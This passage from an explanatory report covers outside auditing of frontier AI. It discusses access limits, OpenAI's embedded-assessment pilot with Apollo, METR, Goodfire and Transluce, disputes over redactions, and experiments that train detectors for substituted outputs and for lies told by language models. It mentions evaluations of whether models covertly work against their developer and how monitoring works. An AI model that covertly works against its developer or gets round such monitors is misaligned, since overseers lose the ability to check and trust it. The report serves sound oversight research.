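All four checks require the underlying records, which outside auditors often don't have. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes *black-box* access, in which an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, from *white-box* access, which includes the activations, weights and architecture. In January 2026, it described outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* noted that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

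For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could read the reasoning directly, but it had to rely partly on the companies' own accounts of their AI use and monitoring. Each company also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

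The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had tighter limits. Goyal and colleagues describe three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could read what the agents had written, but they could not query the main model involved, so they could not test an explanation by running a new experiment on it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

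In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Task | Material or working arrangement |
|---|---|---|
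| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform |
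| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices |

METR is well placed to run the cross-checks because it can sample transcripts and design its own searches within the agreed access. Its monitoring records come from OpenAI's monitors, so they are partly the developer's account. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on the model's internals. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so an outside reader may learn less about the internals than the arrangement suggests.

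The pilot also limits what the public can check. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, which would prevent anyone outside the project from checking the conclusion against that evidence. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

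Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

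Developers have a real interest in protecting trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. But information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

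By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about Apollo's access. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had reduced the assessment's scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

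An auditor who depends on a developer for records also needs to know that the records are genuine. Goyal and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem with 1,500 small classifiers. In some cases, the simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained detectors with varying amounts of access, data and computing power, and found that access to the model's internals was decisive for spotting the substitution, with the early layers helping most.

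They also trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models with roughly 24 to 72 billion parameters. Here, access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access to the internals, so a developer unwilling to share everything could still share something useful. When the detectors faced kinds of lies absent from their training, more access did not always help, but larger detectors still improved the results.
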